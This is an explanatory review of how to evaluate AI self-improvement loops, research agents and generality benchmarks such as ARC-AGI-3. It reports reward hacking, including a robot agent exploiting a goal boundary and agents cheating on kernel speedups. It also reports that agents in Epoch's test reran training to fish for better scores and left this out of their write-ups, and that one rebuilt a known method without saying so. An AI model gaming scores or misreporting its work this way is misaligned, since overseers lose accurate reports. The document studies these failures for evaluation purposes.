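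Each method would need perhaps ten runs per problem, at several budgets between $20 and $2,000, to produce a cost curve. If the elaborate systems' advantage grows with the budget, the advocates of specialised systems are right, and the size of that advantage would show how many problems a user must have to justify the development cost. If the methods perform about equally at every budget, most of the elaborate systems' added complexity is unnecessary. A separate part of the experiment could let each system rewrite the problem on its own, since rewriting by people brought the largest gain in the study by Gideoni and colleagues.

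Expense is probably the main reason nobody has done this. Running five methods ten times each on nine problems would cost $9,000 at $20 per run and $900,000 at $2,000 per run. A version that stopped at $200 per run would cost about $90,000 more than the first stage, which is a lot for a university group but affordable for the companies that sell these systems. That version would cover the range in which Tsoukalas and colleagues found the simple method still competitive.

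## Whether the product or the improvement process got better

A buyer who wants a good program can compare finished programs and their costs without asking how anyone produced them. It is harder to find out whether AI is getting better at improving AI. Chen and colleagues divide their product and process claims into five and set out the evidence each one needs. For a loop that rewrites a coding agent over many rounds, these are the five:

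| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final agent beats the first one | Scores for both on tasks that played no part in selection, from a grader that doesn't share the errors of the loop's own judge |
| Accumulating gains | The agent keeps getting better over the rounds | Such scores for agents from several rounds, on one fixed set of tasks |
| Repeatability | The loop would work again | Two or more complete runs from the same start, with a separate test of each result |
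| Better improver | A later version of the procedure that makes the changes produces better agents than an earlier version | A swap test, in which both versions work on the same starting agent with the same budget |
| Compounding | The improver's own gains are growing | A series of swap tests with growing gains, and the total cost |

Only the first claim is about the product. The other four are about the process, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others. For example, a loop may produce a better agent every time someone runs it, even if the score goes up and down along the way. The first three claims can all be true of a loop whose improver never changes, as in many useful systems. People usually use "recursive self-improvement" to mean one of the last two.

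A loop's own scores can overstate how much its improvements accumulate. Chen and colleagues give the example of ECG-RSI, a loop for training models to read electrocardiograms. Over three rounds, the error rate on the tasks that guided the loop fell from 39.63% to 21.33%. But on seven outside benchmarks, the gains shrank each round, from 13.07 points to 3.01 to 0.38, and scores on three of them fell in the last round.

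### How 99 useless changes can look like progress

When a loop tries 99 useless changes, as in the model by Chen and colleagues, random error alone makes some of them appear better than the current best.

The first change has a 1/2 chance of being accepted, because two equally good systems are equally likely to get the luckier score. The second has to be the luckiest of three, so its chance is 1/3. The 99th has to be the luckiest of 100. The average number of accepted changes is the sum of these chances:

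1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

When none of the changes has any effect, the final recorded score is just the highest of 100 noisy scores. If the errors follow a bell curve, that score is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the true value. The starting score has no such bias, so the recorded gain is inflated by the same amount. If one standard deviation is 2 points, the changes appear to add about 5 points on average. On new tasks with an unbiased grader, the average gain would be zero.

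Real loops usually score every candidate on the same tasks, so the errors in those scores are partly shared. If the errors were identical for all candidates, the loop would accept nothing. The spurious gain could therefore be well below 5 points. The best way to find out is to measure it, for example by running the same loop with shuffled feedback and seeing how much its score appears to rise.

This selection effect occurs in practice. The developers of Athanor, a system for research on post-training, re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones; without the effect, one would expect 11 or 12. Similarly, two models' apparent gains on the NanoGPT speedrun vanished when METR retested them.

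### An auditor with the judge's bias

New tasks offer no protection if the grader makes the same mistakes as the judge inside the loop. Chen and colleagues express this as a simple formula:

overstatement of the gain = λ × increase in the judge's bias

Here λ is the extent to which the auditor shares the judge's bias. Suppose the loop's judge favours long answers, and the loop lengthens its answers until they score 6 points more than they deserve. An auditor that ignores length has a λ of 0 and reports the true gain. An auditor with half the judge's bias has a λ of 0.5 and overstates the gain by 3 points. If the auditor is the same judge with new questions, λ is 1 and it overstates the gain by all 6 points.

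Choosing a judge from a different company may not be enough. In one self-play experiment, the share of answers that a model's own judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families and a strict panel of three judges also accepted many of the wrong answers.

Automatic tests can also miss failures. In a robotics project that ran for 123 rounds, the loop accepted a new skill only after it passed replays, trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. Yet the robot never succeeded at the target task. One test used a spherical boundary to decide whether the robot had reached its goal, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the surface of the sphere.

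### A better improver or an easier start

The hardest problem arises when the improver and the system it works on change together. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. We could imagine that A lacks most of what it needs, while B has a single fault in how it prints its answers.

Suppose an early improver works on A and a later one works on B. The later improver gains eight times as much, so it looks far better, but the two are equally good. Checking that both started from the same score wouldn't reveal the mistake, since A and B both score zero. The opposite mistake is also possible. A system close to the maximum score has little left to gain, so an improver can get better while its gains shrink.

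Repeating the run doesn't necessarily help. If the state of the system completely determines which improver is working on it, we see only one improver for each state. Chen and colleagues prove that any amount of data from such runs is equally consistent with an improver that got much better and one that didn't change. Real loops may not fully meet this condition, because different runs can arrive at similar systems with different improvers, but a loop that edits its own improver comes close to meeting it.

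The swap test solves this by giving both improvers identical copies of the same system, not just systems with equal scores. *Hyperagents* tested whether its improver still helped on new tasks, but moved the program that does the tasks along with it. This gave the improver a head start that could explain its results.

MetaRSI, a system that updates its own improver, is a cleaner case. Its developers made two copies of one released system. The original improver raised one copy's score by 4.9 points, and the updated improver raised the other's by 7.2. Both improvers had the same budget, and the test data was hidden. This is good evidence that the updated improver is better, at least from that starting point. Showing that the gains compound would require a third improver that beats the second by more than the 2.3 points by which the second beat the first.

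The result of a swap test can also depend on the underlying model. An early system called STOP produced a better improver than the one it started with when it used GPT-4, but not when it used the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

### What published studies test

Chen and colleagues checked how often researchers provide such evidence. They found 114 papers in which researchers ran an improvement loop, and in 90 of these the researchers described their own system as recursively self-improving. In 54 of the 90 (60%), the researchers tested the product on tasks that weren't used for selection. In 20 (22%), the researchers ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the results. In 66 (73%), the researchers reported only one run or didn't say how many they did.

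Researchers claimed a better improver in 26 of the papers. This is how they tested the claim:

| Comparison | Papers |
|---|---|
| Swap test with matched budgets | 4 |
| Swap test without a stated matched budget | 3 |
| Changing improver against a frozen one | 7 |
| Some other comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

23 of the 26 papers contain a relevant comparison, but only four contain the comparison that isolates the improver. The new process came out ahead in 22 of the 23 comparisons. That may partly reflect which results researchers choose to publish.

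These figures are less exact than they look, because the coding was largely AI-assisted. A language model read each paper and proposed the codes. A human coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the model's answers, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the human in 174 of them. Chen and colleagues then tightened their rules and recoded the affected items, again with AI assistance, but no human checked most of the codes outside the sample.

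The sample suggests that the headline figures are too high. Of the 22 self-described recursive systems in it, 45% had a test on untouched tasks and 14% had audited reruns, compared with 60% and 22% in the full census. But with only 22 papers, each one shifts a percentage by almost five points.

The count of four in 26 is more reliable because a human coder independently examined all 26 comparisons, but the two sets of codes often differed on whether a paper had stated equal budgets. The census also covers only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, and it counts a test as missing if researchers ran it but didn't report it.

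### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine, built by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and three co-authors, uses tests instead. A coding agent edits its own code to produce a new agent, which then attempts a set of programming tasks. The system archives these agents and chooses which should make further edits, favouring those with high scores.

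The design assumes that an agent that programs better will also be better at reprogramming itself. Its developers included a frozen-improver control, which compares a run where the improver can change with one where it stays fixed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the run with a changing improver ended at 50% and the control run with a frozen improver ended at 40%. If the difference held up over many repeats, changes to the improver must have mattered somewhere in the process, because nothing else differed between the two designs. That would answer the practical question of whether to let a loop edit its own improver.

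But it would not follow that the last improver was better than the first. Perhaps one early change helped a great deal and every later change did slight harm. Or perhaps the changed improver happened to steer the agent towards a design that is easy to improve, and the original improver would have done just as well starting from that design. Chen and colleagues point out more generally that the two runs pass through different systems, so nobody sees the earlier and later improvers work on the same system.

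A swap test would be fairly easy to add. The archive already contains early and late agents, so the developers could have each of them edit a copy of the same code on the same budget, and then test the edited agents on new tasks.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

A later paper, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), provides evidence against the assumption that an agent good at programming is also good at improving itself. It measures how well an agent's own score predicts the best score among its descendants, meaning the agents it produced directly or over several generations. The measurements come from runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, SICA, on 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, another set of programming problems.

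The correlations between an agent's own score and its descendants' best score ranged from 0.27 to 0.44. Even at 0.44, the agent's own score accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in its descendants' best scores. Part of the variation may come from the search itself, since an agent with more descendants has more chances of a high best score. Still, these results make it risky to infer that a better product is also a better improver.

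The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its whole family:

family score = tests passed by the agent and its descendants ÷ tests attempted by them

Suppose agent A passed 6 of 10 tests and its descendants passed 8 of 30, while agent B passed 4 of 10 and its descendants passed 20 of 30. A scored higher itself, but counting descendants' tests too, A's family passed 35% and B's passed 60%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B for further development. The choice is partly random, so that agents with few results still have a chance of being chosen.

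Wang and colleagues compared the three systems from the same starting agent, allowing each 800 attempts at tasks:

| System | SWE-bench Verified (60 problems) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

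The figures for the Darwin Gödel Machine come from a run by Wang and colleagues that used cheaper models, not from its developers' experiments.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead in accuracy is small, and luck could easily explain it. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 34 problems and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 32. Both had used those problems to choose between agents.

The difference in CPU-hours is much larger, at 2.4 times on one benchmark and almost seven times on the other. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine also has a better scheduler, which starts a new job whenever a processor becomes free. Wang and colleagues expected this alone to reduce the hours, so the difference doesn't show that judging agents by their families is a better way to choose them. Running the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule with the new scheduler would show how much each change contributed. CPU-hours also leave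 out the price of calls to GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which could be a large part of the bill.

The evidence for a better product is stronger. In a longer run of 8,000 attempts on the full SWE-bench Verified, the agent's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested it on the 207 problems in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that don't appear in SWE-bench Verified. The starting agent solved 34.8% of them and the final agent 40.1%, a gain of 11 problems. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore carried over. With the same model, the human-designed SWE-agent solved 39.6%, one problem fewer than the final agent, so the two performed about equally well.

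Chen and colleagues, who developed the rival Mendel Gödel Machine, report a less favourable result. They used the Huxley-Gödel Machine as a baseline, and the agent they evolved with it scored 3.4 points lower on the unfamiliar SWE-bench Pro than it had before evolving. They may have taken less care with the baseline than with their own system, but the result suggests that the gains don't always transfer.

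None of these experiments tests whether the Huxley-Gödel Machine's improver got better as it ran. The comparison with the Darwin Gödel Machine uses the same starting agent and the same number of attempts for both, as such a test should. But people designed both search methods, and neither is a self-improved version of the other.

### AIDE² and its ignition test

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, the paper on AIDE², has the most thorough evaluation of the three. Srikanth and colleagues used four outside benchmarks: ALE-Bench (optimisation problems from programming contests), MLE-Bench (Kaggle competitions), FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) and WeatherBench 2 (improving part of a weather-forecasting model). The table compares the starting agent, the agents accepted at steps 47 and 85, and the agent that Weco's engineers developed. The ranges are one standard error.

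| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| Step 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Step 85 | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Human-developed | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final agent's lead over the starting agent is good evidence that the product got better. Its advantage over the human-developed agent is less consistent. The final agent is far ahead on ALE-Bench, but the human-developed agent is a weak baseline there because it scored no better than the stripped-down starting agent. The two are level on FML-Bench and nearly level on MLE-Bench. The final agent scored about twice as high on WeatherBench 2, but this is a single task with three runs, and the human-developed agent's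 results varied widely.

The fixed budget makes these gains more convincing. On three of the benchmarks, each run had a total spending cap of $5 or $15, so an agent couldn't score higher by spending more. The starting agent put its entire history into most of its prompts, while the final agent used a short summary. By the end of a run on ALE-Bench, the final agent's prompts were about 50 times shorter, which left more money for trying solutions. FML-Bench limited runs to 100 steps instead, so the agents could spend different amounts.

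The results for accumulation are mixed. All four scores rose between the start and step 47. Between steps 47 and 85, only the ALE-Bench score clearly improved, although the grade that the loop used for selection kept rising. Srikanth and colleagues tested only two of the seven accepted agents in this way. Chen and colleagues don't count these tests as an audit across rounds in their census.

The seven acceptances add little evidence of real improvement, since under the simple noise model a loop that tried 99 useless changes would accept seven or more about 11% of the time. For noise to produce an average gain as large as AIDE²'s 0.075, the random error in its grades would need a standard deviation of about 0.03, which isn't impossible.

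The two further runs of the loop also improved the selection grade. But Srikanth and colleagues report outside results only for agents from the main run, so the evidence for repeatability depends on the selection grade alone, which is the weakness the outside tests were meant to address in the main run.

They also checked for reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The agents wrote faster versions of small programs for graphics processors, and the researchers tested whether the speedup survived inside a real training program. By their definition, the starting agent cheated in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32%, and the human-developed agent in 39%, only three cases more than the final agent. At least on these tasks, selecting for higher scores didn't make the agents more likely to cheat.

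None of this shows that the improver got better, because the same human-developed agent proposed all 99 rewrites in the main run. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the main run had a fixed improver making a better product.

Srikanth and colleagues ran a separate swap test, which they call the ignition test. They started with the agent from step 47 and had two improvers work on it for 50 steps, with three runs each. One improver was the human-developed agent, and the other was the step-47 agent itself. The average final grade was 0.782 with the human-developed agent as the improver and 0.780 with the step-47 agent.

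The step-47 agent reached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-developed agent, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to conclude that it is faster. The final grades also come from the tasks used for selection, so this test had no outside audit, unlike the main run. The result doesn't rule out a moderately better or worse improver. Srikanth and colleagues call it inconclusive and say they didn't do more runs because of the cost.

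### A swap test for general and specialised improvers

None of the three studies compares a general model with a specialised improver in this way. The same method would work, with the two kinds of improver in place of an earlier and a later version. For example, one could be Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and the other the final agent from AIDE². The test could run as follows:

1. The organisers choose several starting systems and give each improver an identical copy of every one. Some should be untouched. Others should be half-finished systems from earlier runs, with equal numbers from each improver, in case an improver does best when it continues its own work.
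2. Each improver gets the same budget in dollars, covering its tokens and its experiments. The organisers repeat the test with a larger budget and publish preparation costs separately.
3. Each improver works without human help and submits one system before anyone sees the test results.
4. The organisers score the submissions on new tasks, with graders that neither improver had access to. Every submission gets the same allowance for running, so that a system can't win by using more tokens on each task.
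5. They repeat every pairing many times and report the difference for each starting system as well as the average.

The choice of underlying model affects what the test measures. Srikanth and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash in AIDE²'s final harness scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 in the starting harness scored 1,796. Both had $20 per run, although some runs with the starting harness ended early because their prompts grew too long. A good harness can therefore make up for a weaker model. If both improvers used the same model, the test would measure the value of the specialised software, as in the fairest comparisons of code evolution. If each used its normal model, a buyer could use the result to choose between them. The organisers could run both versions.

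The number of runs the organisers would need depends on how much an improver's final scores vary by chance. If scores typically vary by 6 points from run to run, the organisers would need about 63 runs of each improver to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between two improvers. At $500 per run, that would cost $63,000 in total. Detecting a difference of 6 points would take only 16 runs each, or $16,000. With three runs each, as in the ignition test, they could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

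The winner might depend on the starting system. A general model could do better with untouched systems, which have many different faults to find, while the specialised improver could do better with systems that need a long series of careful adjustments. In that case, an average across starting systems would mostly reflect which ones the organisers picked, and separate results for each one would be more useful.

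This test would show which improver is better now, but not whether either is improving. To measure that, the organisers would have to add an earlier version of each, such as AIDE²'s starting agent and an older Claude model. If the newer Claude beat the older one, that would be mainly because Anthropic had trained it, whereas an automated loop produced the harness of AIDE²'s final agent. To test whether improved systems are better at making further improvements, the organisers would also have to use the submitted systems as improvers in a second round, which RSIGym doesn't do. The starting systems for this part would have to be research agents, because a small target model may not be capable enough to do the research.

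## What leaderboards on novel tasks show about generality

A general system does well at tasks unlike those its makers prepared it for. Leaderboards often try to measure this with novel tasks, but "novel" can mean three different things.

- **New items in a known format.** No developer has seen ARC Prize's hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but they all know what an ARC puzzle looks like.
- **A new format.** Before ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, developers had seen only six preview games of that kind.
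- **A problem whose solution the system can't have seen.** An example is the research question of an unpublished paper.

### New puzzles in a familiar format

A model that has only memorised the answers to public puzzles will fail on hidden ones. Success on hidden puzzles therefore shows that the model has learned something about that kind of puzzle, but not that it could solve other kinds.

The gap between a system's public and hidden scores roughly indicates how much familiarity with the public items helps it. In the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was 5.5 points. But a difference in difficulty between the two sets can also cause a gap. A small gap doesn't prove generality either, because practice with the format can raise both scores.

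A developer can give a model that practice without seeing any hidden puzzles, by writing a program that generates thousands of similar puzzles with known answers and training the model on them. Suppose a hidden puzzle requires the solver to find the largest object and reflect it. A model that has practised both steps separately only has to combine them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the winners of the 2025 contest needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

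The measured gap between models can also depend on whether the benchmark is public or private. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. This could be because the makers of open models train harder for public tests, but the post also suggests that private testers may use outside providers whose versions of the open models perform worse.

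Vahdati and colleagues propose comparing scores across versions of a benchmark instead. In their review of 82 approaches, systems of every type scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, which they took as a sign of fundamental limits in the systems' ability to combine rules. That conclusion has not held up well, since both GPT-6.2 and the contest winner passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026.

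ARC-AGI-2 is also harder for people. In the studies that Vahdati and colleagues cite, the average person solved 77% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 60% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 93.0% to 68.8%. Both scores fell by roughly a quarter, but the model's drop was more than twice as large on the log-odds scale. It is therefore hard to tell how much of a drop between versions comes from a lack of generality and how much from harder puzzles.

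### A new format

The change of format in ARC-AGI-3 had a much larger effect. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the new games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records from these two models to see what went wrong. Coding agents did the first reading, and a person checked the findings. The models often identified what a single action did but not how it helped them win. They also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply.

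A model could win a level without understanding the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the false theory that clicking teleported its character. It then failed the second level, which required matching shapes and pushing them. A wrong theory can be enough to pass an early level, which is a good reason for the benchmark to give later levels more weight.

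Still, Opus 4.6's score of 0.5% greatly understates what it could do in the new format, since it did far better on the public games when it had PRO-LONG's searchable log. Much of its trouble seems to have been keeping track of what it had learned.

A high score at launch would have been strong evidence of generality, since developers had little chance to prepare. A high score becomes weaker evidence every month, because developers can study the public games and train new models on similar ones.

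### Claude Opus 5 and the Witness puzzles

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, four months after the benchmark launched. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives two explanations for the jump.

ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's results to better reasoning. Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. It translated some tasks into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do.

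The other explanation is that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on similar games, rewarding it for exploring, discovering rules and correcting its mistakes. Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, so it could have done this without using any of the actual test games. Anthropic has not explained the gain, and there is no direct evidence that it trained for the benchmark.

Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, provides a partial check on whether Opus 5's gains on ARC-AGI-3 carry over to other tasks. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent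 with Opus 5 having been trained on this genre of game, although Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that a worse score on one unusual game could be an isolated case. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, but that they were much smaller.

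The two gains are hard to compare because the same improvement may raise the two scores by different amounts. Under ARC-AGI-3's squared rule, a model that halves the number of actions it needs can quadruple its score on a level, but the same improvement would add nothing on a scale that counted finished levels. A model's ability could therefore improve equally on both benchmarks even if its score rose less on Witness.

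The gain on Witness doesn't establish broad reasoning either. Witness also consists of interactive puzzle games, so training on the genre should help there. Broad reasoning and genre training would each explain a gain on both benchmarks, and neither explanation predicts the size of the gain precisely.

Results on many unfamiliar tasks, including some that are not games, would be more informative. An even better test would compare two versions of Opus 5, one trained on puzzle games and one not, but only Anthropic could run it. General ability may also become harder to distinguish from training on similar tasks over time. Ning compares interactive puzzles to coding, where models first mastered narrow benchmarks such as HumanEval and later became useful coding agents. If developers train models on enough genres, the models may develop a fairly general ability, even if each step looks like preparation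 for a test.

### Do improvements on one task help with others?

Outsiders can't inspect how Anthropic trained Opus 5, but they can study the same question in systems that improve by editing their own notes and code. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had agents practise one game and then tested them on tasks increasingly unlike it.

The researchers used six games, paired so that both games in a pair mainly require the same ability, such as reasoning or planning. An agent played a series of instances of one game and could revise itself after each, but its underlying model stayed fixed. The researchers compared three methods of revision. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons, AHE edits the agent's prompt, tools and harness, and HyperAgents uses an improver program to rewrite the agent's code.

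With three methods and six games, there were 18 combinations of method and practice game. These are the numbers that improved on each kind of test:

| Test after practice | Scores that rose |
|---|---|
| The same instances again | 10 of 18 |
| New instances at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder instances of the same game | 14 of 18 |
| The other game in the pair | 9 of 18 |
| Games that require a different ability (HyperAgents only) | 5 of 8 |

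The first row uses a different baseline from the others. It starts from the agent just before it first met the instance, when it had often already learned from earlier ones, while the other rows compare the final agent with the one that had not practised at all. This explains why the first row shows less improvement than expected, given that agents should find it easiest to improve on instances they have already played.

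Practice almost always helped with new instances of the same game, but it raised the score on the paired game only half the time, about as often as useless changes would by luck. There was probably some real transfer, though, because the rises were generally larger than the falls. Seven of the nine rises were larger than 0.05 on the games' own scales, while six of the seven falls were 0.05 or smaller. The other two scores did not change.

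Transfer also depended on direction. All three methods improved at a game called Sweepmine after practising Hero, but did slightly worse at Hero after practising Sweepmine. A HyperAgents system that had practised Combat scored 1.191 on Farm, slightly better than the 1.179 HyperAgents reached by practising Farm itself.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the 915 lessons and changes that the final agents had kept. It classified 36.5% of those from HyperAgents as applying beyond a single game, compared with 14.2% for ACE and 7.8% for AHE. But HyperAgents improved on the paired game in two of six cases, while ACE did so in four. Six cases per method are too few to rank the methods, but a lesson that sounds general evidently may not help in another game.

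Varied practice helped in some cases. After practising a single fixed instance of Combat, HyperAgents scored 0.772 on new instances of the same difficulty, compared with 1.433 after practising random instances. In Hero, however, practising a single instance gave a slightly higher score at that difficulty than practising random ones.

The practised agents beat the general-purpose agents Codex, Claude Code and DeepSeek Harness on new instances of five of the six games. A practised agent would therefore rank first on a leaderboard for any of those five games, even if its improvements did not help it play the other game in the pair.

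### Do research results carry over?

A research agent may also discover a method that works only in the setting where it was developed. Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on a problem in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one to judge answers. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means the student reaches its full ability. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in another five days for about $18,000.

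The agents' best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. When Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model than those in the experiment, the gain was only half a point and not statistically significant. Anthropic noted that the agents tended to exploit quirks of the models and data they worked with.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a later experiment with better results. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception. The agents' best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the target model. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

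One plausible reason for the difference is that these agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's other abilities. A trick that exploits a quirk of one benchmark is less likely to meet all of these requirements. The later agents also ran a newer model, so the task design may not explain the whole difference.

### Matching a method the models had not seen

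In both of these experiments, any method that raised the scores was acceptable. Epoch AI set a harder target in October 2026 with a test called InnovationEval, which asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently discovered (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper was public, but it was not in the training data of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and neither model had internet access during the test. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new technique that would beat a strong baseline.

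On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But its technique made training considerably slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the parts of the method within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from Sol's existing knowledge of older methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

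Both agents also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns. The same selection effect makes useless changes look like progress in a self-improvement loop, but here the agents recognised that they were inflating their scores.

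Epoch then tested models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

These extra tests affect how to interpret the 15%, because if models struggle to reproduce SDPO even when they know how it works, part of the shortfall comes from difficulty carrying out the experiments rather than a lack of ideas. One could isolate inventiveness by comparing an agent's results when it has to find a technique itself with its results when it is given the paper.

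SDPO is also a demanding standard because Epoch chose it knowing it had worked. Many human projects of similar size produce nothing comparable. An agent that achieves 15% of SDPO's gain is far behind a successful human project, but we don't know how it compares with a typical one.

### Shadow evaluations

Epoch's agents could check their progress against a score. Much research has no such score, and the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research. In what they call shadow evaluations, they gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked its authors to review the result.

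They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other about detecting when the data given to a certain type of prediction model has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in API credits, additional GPU credits and web access.

The original authors scored the agents' papers from 1 to 6. The paper on personas received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The reviewers complained of poorly chosen data, conclusions that went beyond the evidence and writing that was hard to follow.

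The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken GPU environments and produced complete papers, and people had to fix only one software fault. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the relevant survey question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Most of the problems were in the agents' judgement. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents rejected promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. Their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats instead of running a better study.

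Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Their agents started with ambitious claims and withdrew them when the experiments failed. The two tests used different models, but they also gave the agents different incentives. Agents in Epoch's test could raise their score by rerunning a training job, whereas those in the Kirgis test had no comparable number to inflate.

*ResearchGym* provided earlier evidence of occasional success. It tests whether an agent can beat a published paper's baselines without being given the paper's main method. An agent running GPT-5 beat the baselines in only one of 15 attempts, but one of its runs surpassed the published method.

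### Few tasks, few runs and informed graders

Epoch used one human discovery, and Kirgis and colleagues used two papers. An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still get two rejections in a row a quarter of the time, so the rejections alone are weak evidence about the agents' success rate.

The details of the runs provide stronger evidence. The agents' papers were far below the standard, and the same mistakes occurred in all five runs that Kirgis and colleagues carried out, including two pilots. One run repeated a question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. It produced nearly all of the same mistakes, which are therefore hard to attribute to bad luck or to one piece of software.

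Broader tests have begun to appear. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell below the target on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges, where agents had 12 hours and access to H100 processors. Poor results on open research therefore extend beyond three questions.

The reviewers in the shadow evaluations knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have undervalued a different approach. But a preference for their own methods would not explain their complaints about hand-picked data or conclusions that didn't follow. The agents' AI reviewer produced similar criticisms, although Kirgis and colleagues point out that they had no good paper to test it on, so it may reject everything.

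A blind comparison avoids some of these problems. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a study that compared 936 papers by AI agents with recent human preprints. The agents' papers scored higher on rigour and clarity, and the human papers on novelty and significance. About 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

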